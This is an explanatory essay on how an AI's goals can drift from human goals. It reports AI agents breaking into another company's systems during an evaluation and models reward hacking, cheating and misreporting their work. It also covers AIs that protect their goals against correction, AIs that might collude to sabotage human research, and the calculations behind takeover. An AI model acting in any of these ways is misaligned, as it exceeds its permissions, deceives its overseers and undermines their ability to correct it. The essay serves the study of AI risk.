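In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating some of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

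On METR's account, the gap between the agents' goal and what OpenAI wanted could have been fairly narrow. An agent trying to learn how a test works and one trying to do the task well would behave alike in most tests. A weaker agent with the same goal might have guessed at the scoring, or looked for clues in its instructions, and done no damage. These agents were able to break into another company's systems, so a similar gap led to harm, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would lead us to expect.

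However, the gap is narrow only if we measure it by the number of situations where the two aims conflict. If we measure it by the largest disagreement, it is wide, because people would much rather see an agent fail a test than break into a company to pass it. The incident also wasn't a controlled experiment that held the agents' goals fixed and varied their capability, so we can't infer from it how quickly harm grows with optimisation power, or whether a weaker agent would have behaved well.

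It reveals even less about what the agents ultimately wanted, if they had any stable final goals. Knowing how a test works is useful to an agent whether it wants a high score, wants to finish the task, or wants to look good so that developers will give it more freedom. Training might also have taught the agents to look for scoring rules as a habit, with no further goal behind it. Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by telling similar agents in a sealed test exactly how the scoring works and seeing whether they still try to break out.

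## How self-improvement could widen or narrow the gap

Studies of overoptimisation keep an AI's objective fixed while its capability rises, but a system that rewrites its own code or trains its own successor could also change its objective. If its goals stay the same through every round of self-improvement, any initial gap becomes permanent. If they change, the gap could grow or shrink.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

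An agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it already has. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, its future self would work against what it now values, so it has a strong reason to refuse. He calls this resistance to goal changes a drive, meaning a tendency that sufficiently advanced AIs will have unless their designers counteract it. Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals matters even more to such an agent than survival, since software can copy itself. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need to keep running if a copy with the same goal keeps making them.

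An AI that protects its goals keeps the gap at whatever size it was when the AI became able to resist changes. Suppose an AI wants the world at 0.3 on the line from 0 to 1, scores a state at x as 1 − (x − 0.3)², and can move the world wherever it likes. If developers changed its target to the human ideal at 0, people would gain 0.09. But the AI would score the resulting world at 0.91 instead of 1, so it would resist the change even if it understood why people wanted it. An AI with a target of 0.01 would also resist changes, which would protect people if someone tried to give it a worse goal.

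### When an agent would accept a new goal

Omohundro allows a few exceptions in which an agent would change its own goals. It might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them. It might also delete part of its utility function to save storage, if it expected never to need that part. Bostrom adds that an agent could have the goal of becoming more compassionate, and that people who decide to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet care much about children.

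In all these cases, the change serves the agent's present goals and may not bring it closer to what people want. People have more influence while they can still switch the AI off. Suppose the AI with a target of 0.3 must choose between a new target of 0.1 and a shutdown that would leave the world at 0.6. It scores the world at 0.91 after a shutdown and 0.96 with the new target, so it would accept the new target, and the gap would shrink by two-thirds. It might instead pretend to accept and wait until it was stronger. If it could prevent the shutdown, it would no longer have this reason to accept.

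This assumes that the AI has a settled goal to protect. Current language models may not have one, since how much of one outcome they appear willing to trade for another changes when they write an essay instead of answering a question. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to work out its goals and write them down explicitly, so that later versions of itself serve them. Bostrom notes that people sometimes change their final goals to make them more consistent.

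Suppose an AI puts passing the tests above honesty when it writes code, but puts honesty first when it talks to people. To write down one set of priorities, it would have to choose which comes first. Choosing honesty would narrow the gap, and choosing the tests would widen it. The AI might not know in advance which it would choose.

### Small errors over many rounds

An AI could also make mistakes when it builds its successor, giving the successor a different goal. Suppose the first AI has a gap of 0.1, and each successor's goal shifts by 0.05 in a random direction. If we ignore the ends of the line, the typical gap after n rounds (the square root of the average squared gap) is √(0.1² + n × 0.05²). The table compares this case with one where the AI passes on its goal perfectly and one where people halve the gap before each new shift.

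| Rounds | Goal passed on perfectly | Random shifts | Random shifts, with people halving the gap each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

A random shift is as likely to go towards the human ideal as away from it, but a shift away lowers value on the smooth value curve by more than an equal shift towards it raises value. The average loss therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.04 after 12 rounds. If training pushed every successor in the same wrong direction, the gap would reach 0.7 after 12 rounds.

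A self-improving AI that protects its goal prevents random shifts in that goal, but it also prevents people from correcting it. People get the best result when its successors remain open to correction, even though those successors' goals keep shifting.

### Salib's argument that AIs will refuse to improve themselves

Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to stop AIs from improving themselves, because an AI designed with an aversion to changing its own code might build other agents to do the work. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that most AIs would have good reasons not to improve themselves, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, just as it would threaten people.

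Salib, a law professor, imagines a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts to dismantle the hardware that the old one runs on. The paperclip AI could try to avoid this in several ways:

1. It could give its successor a copy of its own reward function. But if the function credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal.
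2. It could connect both AIs to a single reward function, so that they gain or lose reward together. But the first AI may not care about that function. Training that rewarded paperclips might have taught it to value bending metal, while the same reward teaches its successor to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a disaster.
3. It could try to pass on the goal it actually learned. To do this, it would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which is a large part of the alignment problem that people haven't solved.

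Salib supports the second step with an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

Whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successor. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain how it applies to AIs. Aligning a successor is probably the hardest, because few of the possible capable AIs would be aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level, "at least if AIs have their way", giving people a chance to solve alignment first. If an AI solved it first, it could improve itself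 as far as possible without changing its goal.

### Would the risk be enough to stop them?

An AI can benefit from building a successor even if it isn't sure that their goals match. Suppose the AI with a target of 0.3 can move the world only from 0.6 to 0.45, which it scores at about 0.98. If a successor could move the world to its own target, the first AI would score the result higher whenever the two targets were less than 0.15 apart. It would be indifferent between successors with targets of 0.2 and 0.4, although the second target is twice as far from the human ideal.

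If the AI valued only states within 0.01 of its target, moving the world to 0.45 would achieve nothing by its own standard. It would then lose nothing by building a successor that might not share its goal, unless waiting would let it build a more reliable one. Salib's pause makes sense for an AI that expects to solve alignment later, but less sense for one that developers are about to replace. An AI with a 10% chance of lasting long enough to solve the problem would do better to build a successor today if that successor had a 30% chance of sharing its goal.

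Salib answers that a few AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, for example by showing one another their code. They might agree to slow human researchers down by corrupting data and adding bugs. This sabotage would delay the AIs' replacement, but it would not be safe.

An AI could also become more capable without creating a new agent. It could run on faster processors, add memory, learn more about the world, use narrow programs as tools, or make temporary copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities, and that groups of agents often behave in ways their members don't intend, as companies and governments do. He concedes that faster hardware is a limited and relatively low-risk improvement, but building it might require a semiconductor factory, which people could notice.

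Testing each change and keeping a backup would help only if the AI noticed the problem in time, because a version with a changed goal would have no reason to restore the old one. Still, these options weaken Salib's conclusion, because an AI unwilling to risk training a successor could improve a great deal through safer changes.

Some goals might also be easier than others for an AI to pass on to a successor. Bostrom expects it to be easier to build an AI that calculates the digits of pi than one with human-like values. The pi AI might also find it easier to build a successor that shares its goal, since it could write the goal in a few lines of code and check whether a proposed successor followed it. An AI that cared about friendship, fairness and discovery would have much more to check. If simple goals are easier to pass on, AIs with goals far from ours could improve themselves sooner than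 AIs with nearly human goals, so the most capable AIs would tend to be those with goals furthest from ours.

However, only AIs that represent their simple goals explicitly have this advantage. An AI trained with today's methods might learn a messier goal than "calculate pi" and have as much trouble finding it in its parameters as Salib's paperclip AI would.

### Narrow training can change behaviour widely

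Experiments on present models support Salib's assumption that training can have effects nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained finished language models on examples of code with security holes, written without any warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

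*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment after narrow training spreads unevenly across test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Developers might eventually be able to forecast some of these changes, but the paper concerns narrow training by people, and a self-improving AI might change much more at once.

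Learning to cheat can have a similar effect, as it did in the Anthropic model that went on to sabotage unrelated work. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. After one pass through the problems, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

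Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AIs. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law so that its own trading programme would expand. The models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across separate runs, clearly higher than the scores of models that hadn't learned to cheat.

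Two changes to the training kept the scores low: repairing the tests so that cheating didn't work, and telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The second, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was the remedy Anthropic had used. Models trained with it still cheated, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

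### Fixes that last only until the next cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such fixes remove misalignment or only hide it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then repeated the questions but told the models to format their answers as if they were Python code. With only 20% insecure code in training, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

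The same pattern appeared with recipes. GPT-4o was trained on a set in which one recipe in five was for a poisonous fish dish and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Some models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when prompts contained code-related cues, even after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Cues could also trigger some misalignment after inoculation prompting, although less when the model was trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

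Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat, which is closer to what a developer would need if an AI would later train itself. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model expressed this view in interviews and defended it in debates, but after the same coding exercise it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. The method did work when they used it to create a new association between cheating and particular ethical views, rather than to break the existing one between cheating and bad behaviour.

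In all these experiments, people chose the training data, and no model was improving itself. The changes in behaviour also don't prove that the models acquired new final goals. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn different characters for different contexts, and a coding cue might bring out a worse one. But an AI that trained its successor with similar methods could change the successor much more than it intended, as people did in these experiments.

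### Could good behaviour spread too?

If training on one kind of bad behaviour produces others, training on one kind of good behaviour might make a model better in many ways. Developers then wouldn't have to teach every human value separately, and each round of improvement could narrow the gap. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts this as a minor reason for optimism, mainly about relatively weak AIs.

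The same page raises two doubts. The first is that a model's idea of goodness may only resemble real goodness, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish on ethical grounds. If a superintelligence reshaped the world to fit such an idea as fully as possible, the result could be terrible. The second doubt is that the idea may not control the AI's behaviour at all, but only the character it plays in some conversations.

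The experiments with cues are another reason for caution. Helpful chat data improved the models' answers to ordinary questions, but not their behaviour in every context that the bad training had affected. Good behaviour does seem to spread, so training could still narrow the gap in most everyday situations. But it could leave the gap unchanged in some rare ones, and for a powerful AI, one rare situation could matter more than all the others.

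### How far AI-led research has come

In June 2026, *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro thought AI couldn't yet build better AI on its own, but was probably heading that way. By then, Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic put into use. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company also found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

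According to these figures, AI already contributes a great deal to its own improvement, but leading a quarter of the work hasn't yet produced the runaway gains that premise 1 requires. The figures are also only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, because people decide whether to build the successors that Claude helps to build, and Claude may have no stable long-term goal that a successor could threaten.

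While people supervise each round of self-improvement, they can correct errors before the next one. But as AIs do more of the research, people will depend more on the AIs' own reports. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, hiding problems and sometimes cheating on long, difficult tasks. Other copies of the AI that were asked to review the work often missed the cheating unless told to look for it, and occasionally missed it even when told exactly what kind to look for.

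This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. He suspects that training rewards work for looking successful when its quality is hard to check. He gives a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but thinks similar ones will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree. Judging whether a new AI shares human goals may well be such a task. If an AI that has learned to look successful wrongly reports that its successor is aligned, people who trust the report could carry the error into every later round of self-improvement.

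### Why one measurement isn't enough

Suppose developers accurately measure the gap between an AI's goals and human goals and find that it is small. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping the gap small, the chance that 12 in a row will do so is 54%. Even an accurate measurement of the original AI could therefore be a poor guide to the twelfth successor's goals.

If developers tested the model after each round, caught nine out of ten failures and fixed every one they caught, the chance of getting through 12 rounds without a large gap would rise to 94%. But this assumes that the tests are equally good every round. A test could miss the same fault each time if it lacks the cue that triggers it, as the ordinary questions did for the models trained on insecure code. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents made the model's answers look better before the coding exercise but made its behaviour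 worse afterwards.

Even if the AI's goal never changes, an old measurement of the gap may not cover outcomes that new abilities make possible. Developers would therefore have to test for situations that the previous AI couldn't bring about, before the new one could act on them.

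## Whether very different goals all end in the same harm

Measuring the goal gap would matter much less if nearly every goal except ours led to the same outcome. Suppose one AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. People have some use for paperclips and hardly any for the trillionth digit of pi, so the paperclip goal is arguably closer to ours. But both AIs could use all the matter and energy they can get, including what keeps people alive. If both would kill everyone to get it, harm stops increasing once a goal is far enough from ours.

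This argument is about the resources an AI would take while pursuing its goals. Value fragility would also make harm level off, but because of what the world would be like once the AI had what it wanted. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there is too little energy to finish both projects, the two people are probably in conflict.

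### From any goal to the same means

The argument combines instrumental convergence with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, his claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal:

1. Intelligence alone doesn't give an AI human goals.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is usually more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and controls more resources.
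3. AIs with very different final goals will therefore pursue these things.
4. People need many of the same resources, and they could interfere with the AI or switch it off.
5. An AI that is powerful enough will take the resources and prevent the interference.

Step 1 is only about what is possible. Carlsmith compares it to saying that a gun can fire at many targets, which doesn't mean nobody can aim it.

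In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends the last two steps for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that such an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone just because there is far more energy elsewhere. It could use the Sun's energy and also burn Earth's plants and animals, as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build another with different goals.

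MIRI's *The Problem* adds that heat and waste from fast-growing machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within months. Trade might not protect us either. The economist David Ricardo showed that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI points out that the stronger party has no reason to trade if it gains more by overpowering the weaker. After the invention of the car, people replaced horses instead of continuing to trade with them.

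None of these reasons depends on what the AI ultimately wants, provided that more resources would help it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Several researchers have tried to prove step 2 mathematically, and most of their theorems build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, presents a simplified version. An AI moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state s measures how well the AI could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

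Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [best total reward starting from s − reward of s]

As before, γ is the discount factor. Subtracting the reward of s means that power depends only on what the AI can do next.

Suppose an AI can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, starting at any of them and moving freely between them. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state. Each state in the room has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the AI does better by entering the room in the other 18.

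Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one choice gives the AI every option that a second choice would, once we relabel the states, and the AI can't reach either set of states in any other way. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states make the first choice optimal as make the second optimal. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state the AI can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

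The theorem by Turner and colleagues supports the idea that harm levels off as the gap in goals widens, because reward functions that have little else in common can lead to the same choice. But the theorem isn't about people or resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that AIs that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

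### How useful power becomes dangerous

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe runs together three claims:

1. Power would help to achieve many different goals.
2. Many different AIs would pursue power.
3. Many different AIs would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money, but few commit robbery to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Likewise, an AI that had a use for power would disempower humanity to get it only if it cared so little about the consequences that it found doing so acceptable.

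The theorem is closest to the first claim. Power in the model means the ability to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wants to save whales has a reason to want power too. Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an AI's rewards reveals much about its behaviour. Suppose the AI in the example gives shutdown a reward of 3 and the states in the room 2, 1 and 0. It will shut down, and the 18 arrangements that favour the room don't change that. They matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad compares this to a decent person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who wouldn't become much more likely to commit a crime if more crimes were added to the list.

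He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 27 states and the room has three, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in 90% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most AIs should go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to keep AIs harmless. But an AI might see that all 27 states amount to much the same thing, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

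A defender could answer that only the differences an AI cares about should count, and that the outside world contains more of those than any dreamland. This is plausible for an AI that wants paperclips or digits of pi, but it assumes something about the AI's goals. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Dmitri Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that we can't show that AIs will seek power in a dangerous way without assuming more about their goals. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that superintelligent AIs may favour choices that keep their options open. But disempowering people might close options, for example by leaving the AI fewer agents to interact with. And an AI that tends to preserve its options doesn't necessarily tend to make them as secure as possible.

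Grace tests the argument by applying it to companies. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they seek power, and they can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. There may be good reasons to treat AI differently. Companies consist of people, for instance, and don't pursue their goals very consistently. But the argument would then have to include those reasons.

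### What defenders can reply

MIRI argues that we should expect AIs to be single-minded because developers want systems that can complete long, difficult projects, which require pursuing an objective despite obstacles. If the objective is to push a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. The chess program Stockfish adapts its tactics to its opponent's moves but always plays to win. MIRI thinks this persistence would make a superhuman AI useful, but also deadly if its goals were wrong.

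This is a good reason to expect an AI to be persistent, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about nothing else. A surgeon can do everything possible to save a patient and still refuse to take an organ from someone in the waiting room. Developers would need to give an AI a similar limit, and MIRI doubts that they know how. It compares present training methods to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain behaviour with the whip, but doesn't come to share your wish to survive.

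Thorstad is more optimistic because of language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no, explaining that its goal would be to reduce suffering and save lives. But a model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of its goals, and GPT-4o had nothing to gain from saying yes.

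Neither side has settled how often training would produce an AI that wants power strongly enough to disempower people. But the arguments on both sides show that the answer depends on particular features of the AI's goals, some of which have little to do with how much those goals differ from ours.

### A modest alien and an unlimited friend

Thorstad mentions a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but presumably harmless. To be dangerous, he suggests, an AI would have to have a more specific fault, such as one of these:

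- It sees much less harm in disempowering people than it should.
- It values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

An AI whose goals differ only slightly from ours can still care too much about another goal. Suppose the tea AI shares all our values and counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1 million points, but it also gets 0.001 points for every extra cup of green tea. An advertising campaign that sells a million cups gains it 1,000 points, far too few to justify a takeover. But if it controlled everyone, it could make all 8 billion of us drink three extra cups a day. In about six weeks, we would drink a trillion cups, and it would gain a billion points.

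Suppose another AI's only goal is to have a million paperclips. It shares none of our values, but making them takes only about a tonne of steel, which it could buy.

| | Wants a limited amount | Wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shares our other values | Tea can add at most 1,000 points, so it never justifies a takeover | Tea can add a billion points, so it outweighs the loss of 1 million |
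| Shares none of our values | A million paperclips take a tonne of steel | The AI could use everything on Earth |

The AI that wants a million paperclips has much more alien goals than the tea AI with no limit, but it would probably do far less harm. The tea AI's goals are close to ours for ordinary amounts of tea but not for trillions of cups, so whether it counts as close to us depends on which amounts we compare.

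An AI that wants only a limited amount of something could still be dangerous. If it maximises its chance of having made a million paperclips, it could never be certain that it had succeeded, so it might keep counting them and guarding them from thieves. But if it was already 99.9999% sure, even total control of the world could raise its chance of success by only one in a million. It would have no reason to risk a war for that unless it was almost certain to win. Since it doesn't care about people, though, we would be safe only as long as buying steel for the paperclips was easier than stealing it.

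The risk of harm also depends on how far ahead an AI looks. If it gives each year half the weight of the year before, everything after the tenth year counts for less than a thousandth of the total. It would have little reason to spend ten years preparing a takeover that would benefit it only afterwards. Grace points out that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may not be much demand for AIs that do. AIs could still develop long-term goals that nobody intended.

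Goals can also be limited in space. An AI that cares only about one factory has no use for other galaxies, although it might want control over anyone who could close the factory. Some goals need little of what people use. An AI that wants to arrange rocks into one pattern on the far side of the Moon would hardly compete with us. If it wanted to make as many patterns as possible, Soares's argument would apply, because energy from Earth would help it make more.

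Finally, a goal can restrict the means an AI uses. Grace imagines AIs that try to maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In this scenario, people buy enormous amounts from Amazon, and many wonder whether they buy too much, but murdering everyone is never the AIs' best strategy. The restriction is only as good as the AI's understanding of it, and a clever lawyer can do great damage without breaking the law. Still, an AI that won't kill is much safer than one with the same goal and no such limit.

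### What an AI would gain by taking over

Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to want control, but Grace argues that for most goals the reason is far too weak to make a takeover worthwhile. She uses her own wish for good romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help her find it, but she doesn't consider trying because it would take enormous effort and resources. A takeover would probably be easier for a powerful AI than for her, but we would need to know how much easier before concluding that it was the AI's best option.

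Carlsmith breaks this decision into five factors:

1. how much the AI values the best future it could have without taking over;
2. how much it values the future it would create after taking over;
3. how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed;
4. its chance of success;
5. how much it dislikes trying and failing.

One simple way to combine these is to let B be the value of not taking over, A the value of the world after a takeover, I the cost of using means the AI dislikes, F the value of a failed attempt and p the chance of success. Trying is then worthwhile for the AI if:

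p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

Suppose A is 100 and F is 0. The chance of success would have to exceed the following levels.

| Value of not taking over | No dislike of the means (I = 0) | Some dislike of the means (I = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | Never worthwhile |
| 50 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% |

Writers usually invoke value fragility to explain why people would dislike a world run by an AI. Carlsmith uses this framework to apply the idea to the AI as well. If small differences in values matter that much, the AI would also dislike a world run by people. It might see little difference between losing to humanity and losing everything, as in the bottom row, and then even a 2% chance of success would be worth taking.

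If takeover is very easy, value fragility matters much less to whether an AI would attempt one. An AI that values a human-run world at 99 out of 100 would take over to gain the last point if it were 99.9% sure of success and didn't mind the means. An AI that values that world at only 1 wouldn't try if its chance of success were 0.5%. A larger gap between an AI's goals and human goals therefore doesn't always lead to a takeover attempt, and an AI with a smaller gap may be the one that tries. Carlsmith thinks that when takeover is very easy, even a virtuous AI could have some reason to take control, unless it objected to doing so. What it did afterwards might be quite good for people.

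An AI can also have a high B without having goals close to ours. The AI that wants a million paperclips would be fully satisfied with a human-run world if someone gave it a million paperclips. People could therefore make a takeover less attractive by offering an AI, say, 1% of the world's resources if it cooperated. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, the offer would raise B only to 1. If it valued them by their square root, B would be 10. If a small share satisfied it completely, B would be 100, and it would have nothing to gain by taking over. Alien but modest goals can therefore be easier to accommodate than nearly human ones.

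Carlsmith stresses that such commitments must be credible, since an AI that expected people to break the deal would ignore it. He also gives other reasons an AI might accept human control. People may not optimise the future as intensely as value fragility assumes, and the AI may care about finishing its present task or following instructions. If it needed many other AIs to help it take over, it would have to share the gains with them.

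### Would a tiny amount of concern be enough?

If harm levels off only for AIs that don't care about us at all, even slight concern for us could make a large difference. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, would be "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99%. He guessed that killing them would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would set the AI back mainly by slowing its growth, since it would have to keep Earth habitable, but he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which is a tiny loss on the scale of the universe.

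Christiano argued that most minds probably have complicated preferences, so it would be odd to feel confident that an AI had no preference at all about the civilisation that created it. He pointed out that people would spend much more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on all kinds of causes, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources and the AI would give up a millionth to do it, the AI is willing to give up a thousand times what is needed.

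A small preference could also work against us. An AI might slightly dislike people, or value some other use of Earth more than our survival. People spend money on protecting animals, but far more on eating them. Christiano accepted that an AI's preferences might conflict with human survival, but he objected to the idea that AIs would kill us because they had no preference either way.

Soares replied that he had meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something roughly like humans, but he doubted that this would save us. People who want to preserve nature might change it to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI that valued something like humanity might replace us with a version it preferred, and Soares would count that as killing us. He also acknowledged that an AI might keep records of our brains to sell to aliens,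 and said he wasn't highly confident about such details.

The two men also cared about different losses. Soares mainly wanted the future of the universe to be wonderful, so it mattered little to him whether a few people survived on a small share of its resources. Another commenter answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die. If an AI took the galaxies but left us Earth and enough sunlight, we might lose very little compared with the present world. But if value grows in proportion to resources, we would still lose almost everything compared with the best achievable future. An AI that cared enough to spend a billionth of its resources on us could therefore prevent our extinction while hardly changing the regret, which is the loss relative to that best future.

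A third commenter estimated that if a misaligned AI took over, it would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people. The commenter later lowered this to about 20%, and put the chance that more than half would die at 40%. These figures are extremely rough and rest partly on speculation about how AIs might bargain with one another or with distant civilisations.

Christiano thought that indifference was a less likely cause of human extinction than conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay would hardly matter to an AI that already controlled the world, but it could decide a war. If leaving people alone raised an AI's chance of losing to a rival by 10 percentage points, sparing us would mean giving up a tenth of everything it hoped to gain, which is a hundred million times as much as a billionth. So a small concern for people that would protect us from a secure AI might not protect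 us from one fighting for control, even if both AIs' goals were equally far from ours.

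## Slightly wrong goals that could be worse than alien ones

An AI that cares a little about people might keep us alive, but this would help us only if our lives were worth living. An indifferent AI that takes all the resources may leave a universe without minds, while one that cares about minds but gets a detail wrong could fill the universe with minds that suffer. Most people would find the suffering worse than the empty universe, even though the goals of the AI that caused it seem closer to ours.

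Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, develops this argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. It depends on three assumptions:

1. An indifferent AI would create few minds that can suffer.
2. An AI that cares about what people value would create many minds.
3. A small error in its goal could make those minds miserable.

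In a scenario Tomasik calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it makes creatures whose abnormal brains give them severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

Sotala and Gloor (2017) suggest in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that an AI could also go wrong by learning our values too faithfully from history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the "lascivious" dreams it might cause mattered more than the pain. An AI that gave such views too much weight might share most of our values and still create more suffering than one with completely different goals.

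Sotala and Gloor use the term "s-risk" for the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering in Earth's history. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those were miserable, the miserable minds would outnumber the people alive today by about a million to one.

In an example with made-up values for five possible futures, an AI with slightly wrong goals can match human goals better than a paperclip-maximizing AI does and still do more harm.

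| Future | Value to people | Near-miss AI's score | Paperclip AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minds | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A small, happy civilisation | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| A universe full of happy minds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A universe full of tortured minds | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A universe full of mentally ill minds | −8 | 11 | 0 |

The near-miss AI agrees with people about the first four futures. In the last, it mistakes the mentally ill minds for happy ones. It scores that future at 11 because these minds take slightly fewer resources to make, so there can be more of them. Its scores correlate with the human values at 0.47, and the paperclip AI's at 0.21. But it chooses the last future, worth −8, while the paperclip AI chooses the first, worth 0. If we measure the gap by the largest disagreement instead, the near-miss AI is further from people, with a gap of 19 points to the paperclip AI's 10.

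### One wrong sign

In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning about his Gmail account was real. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

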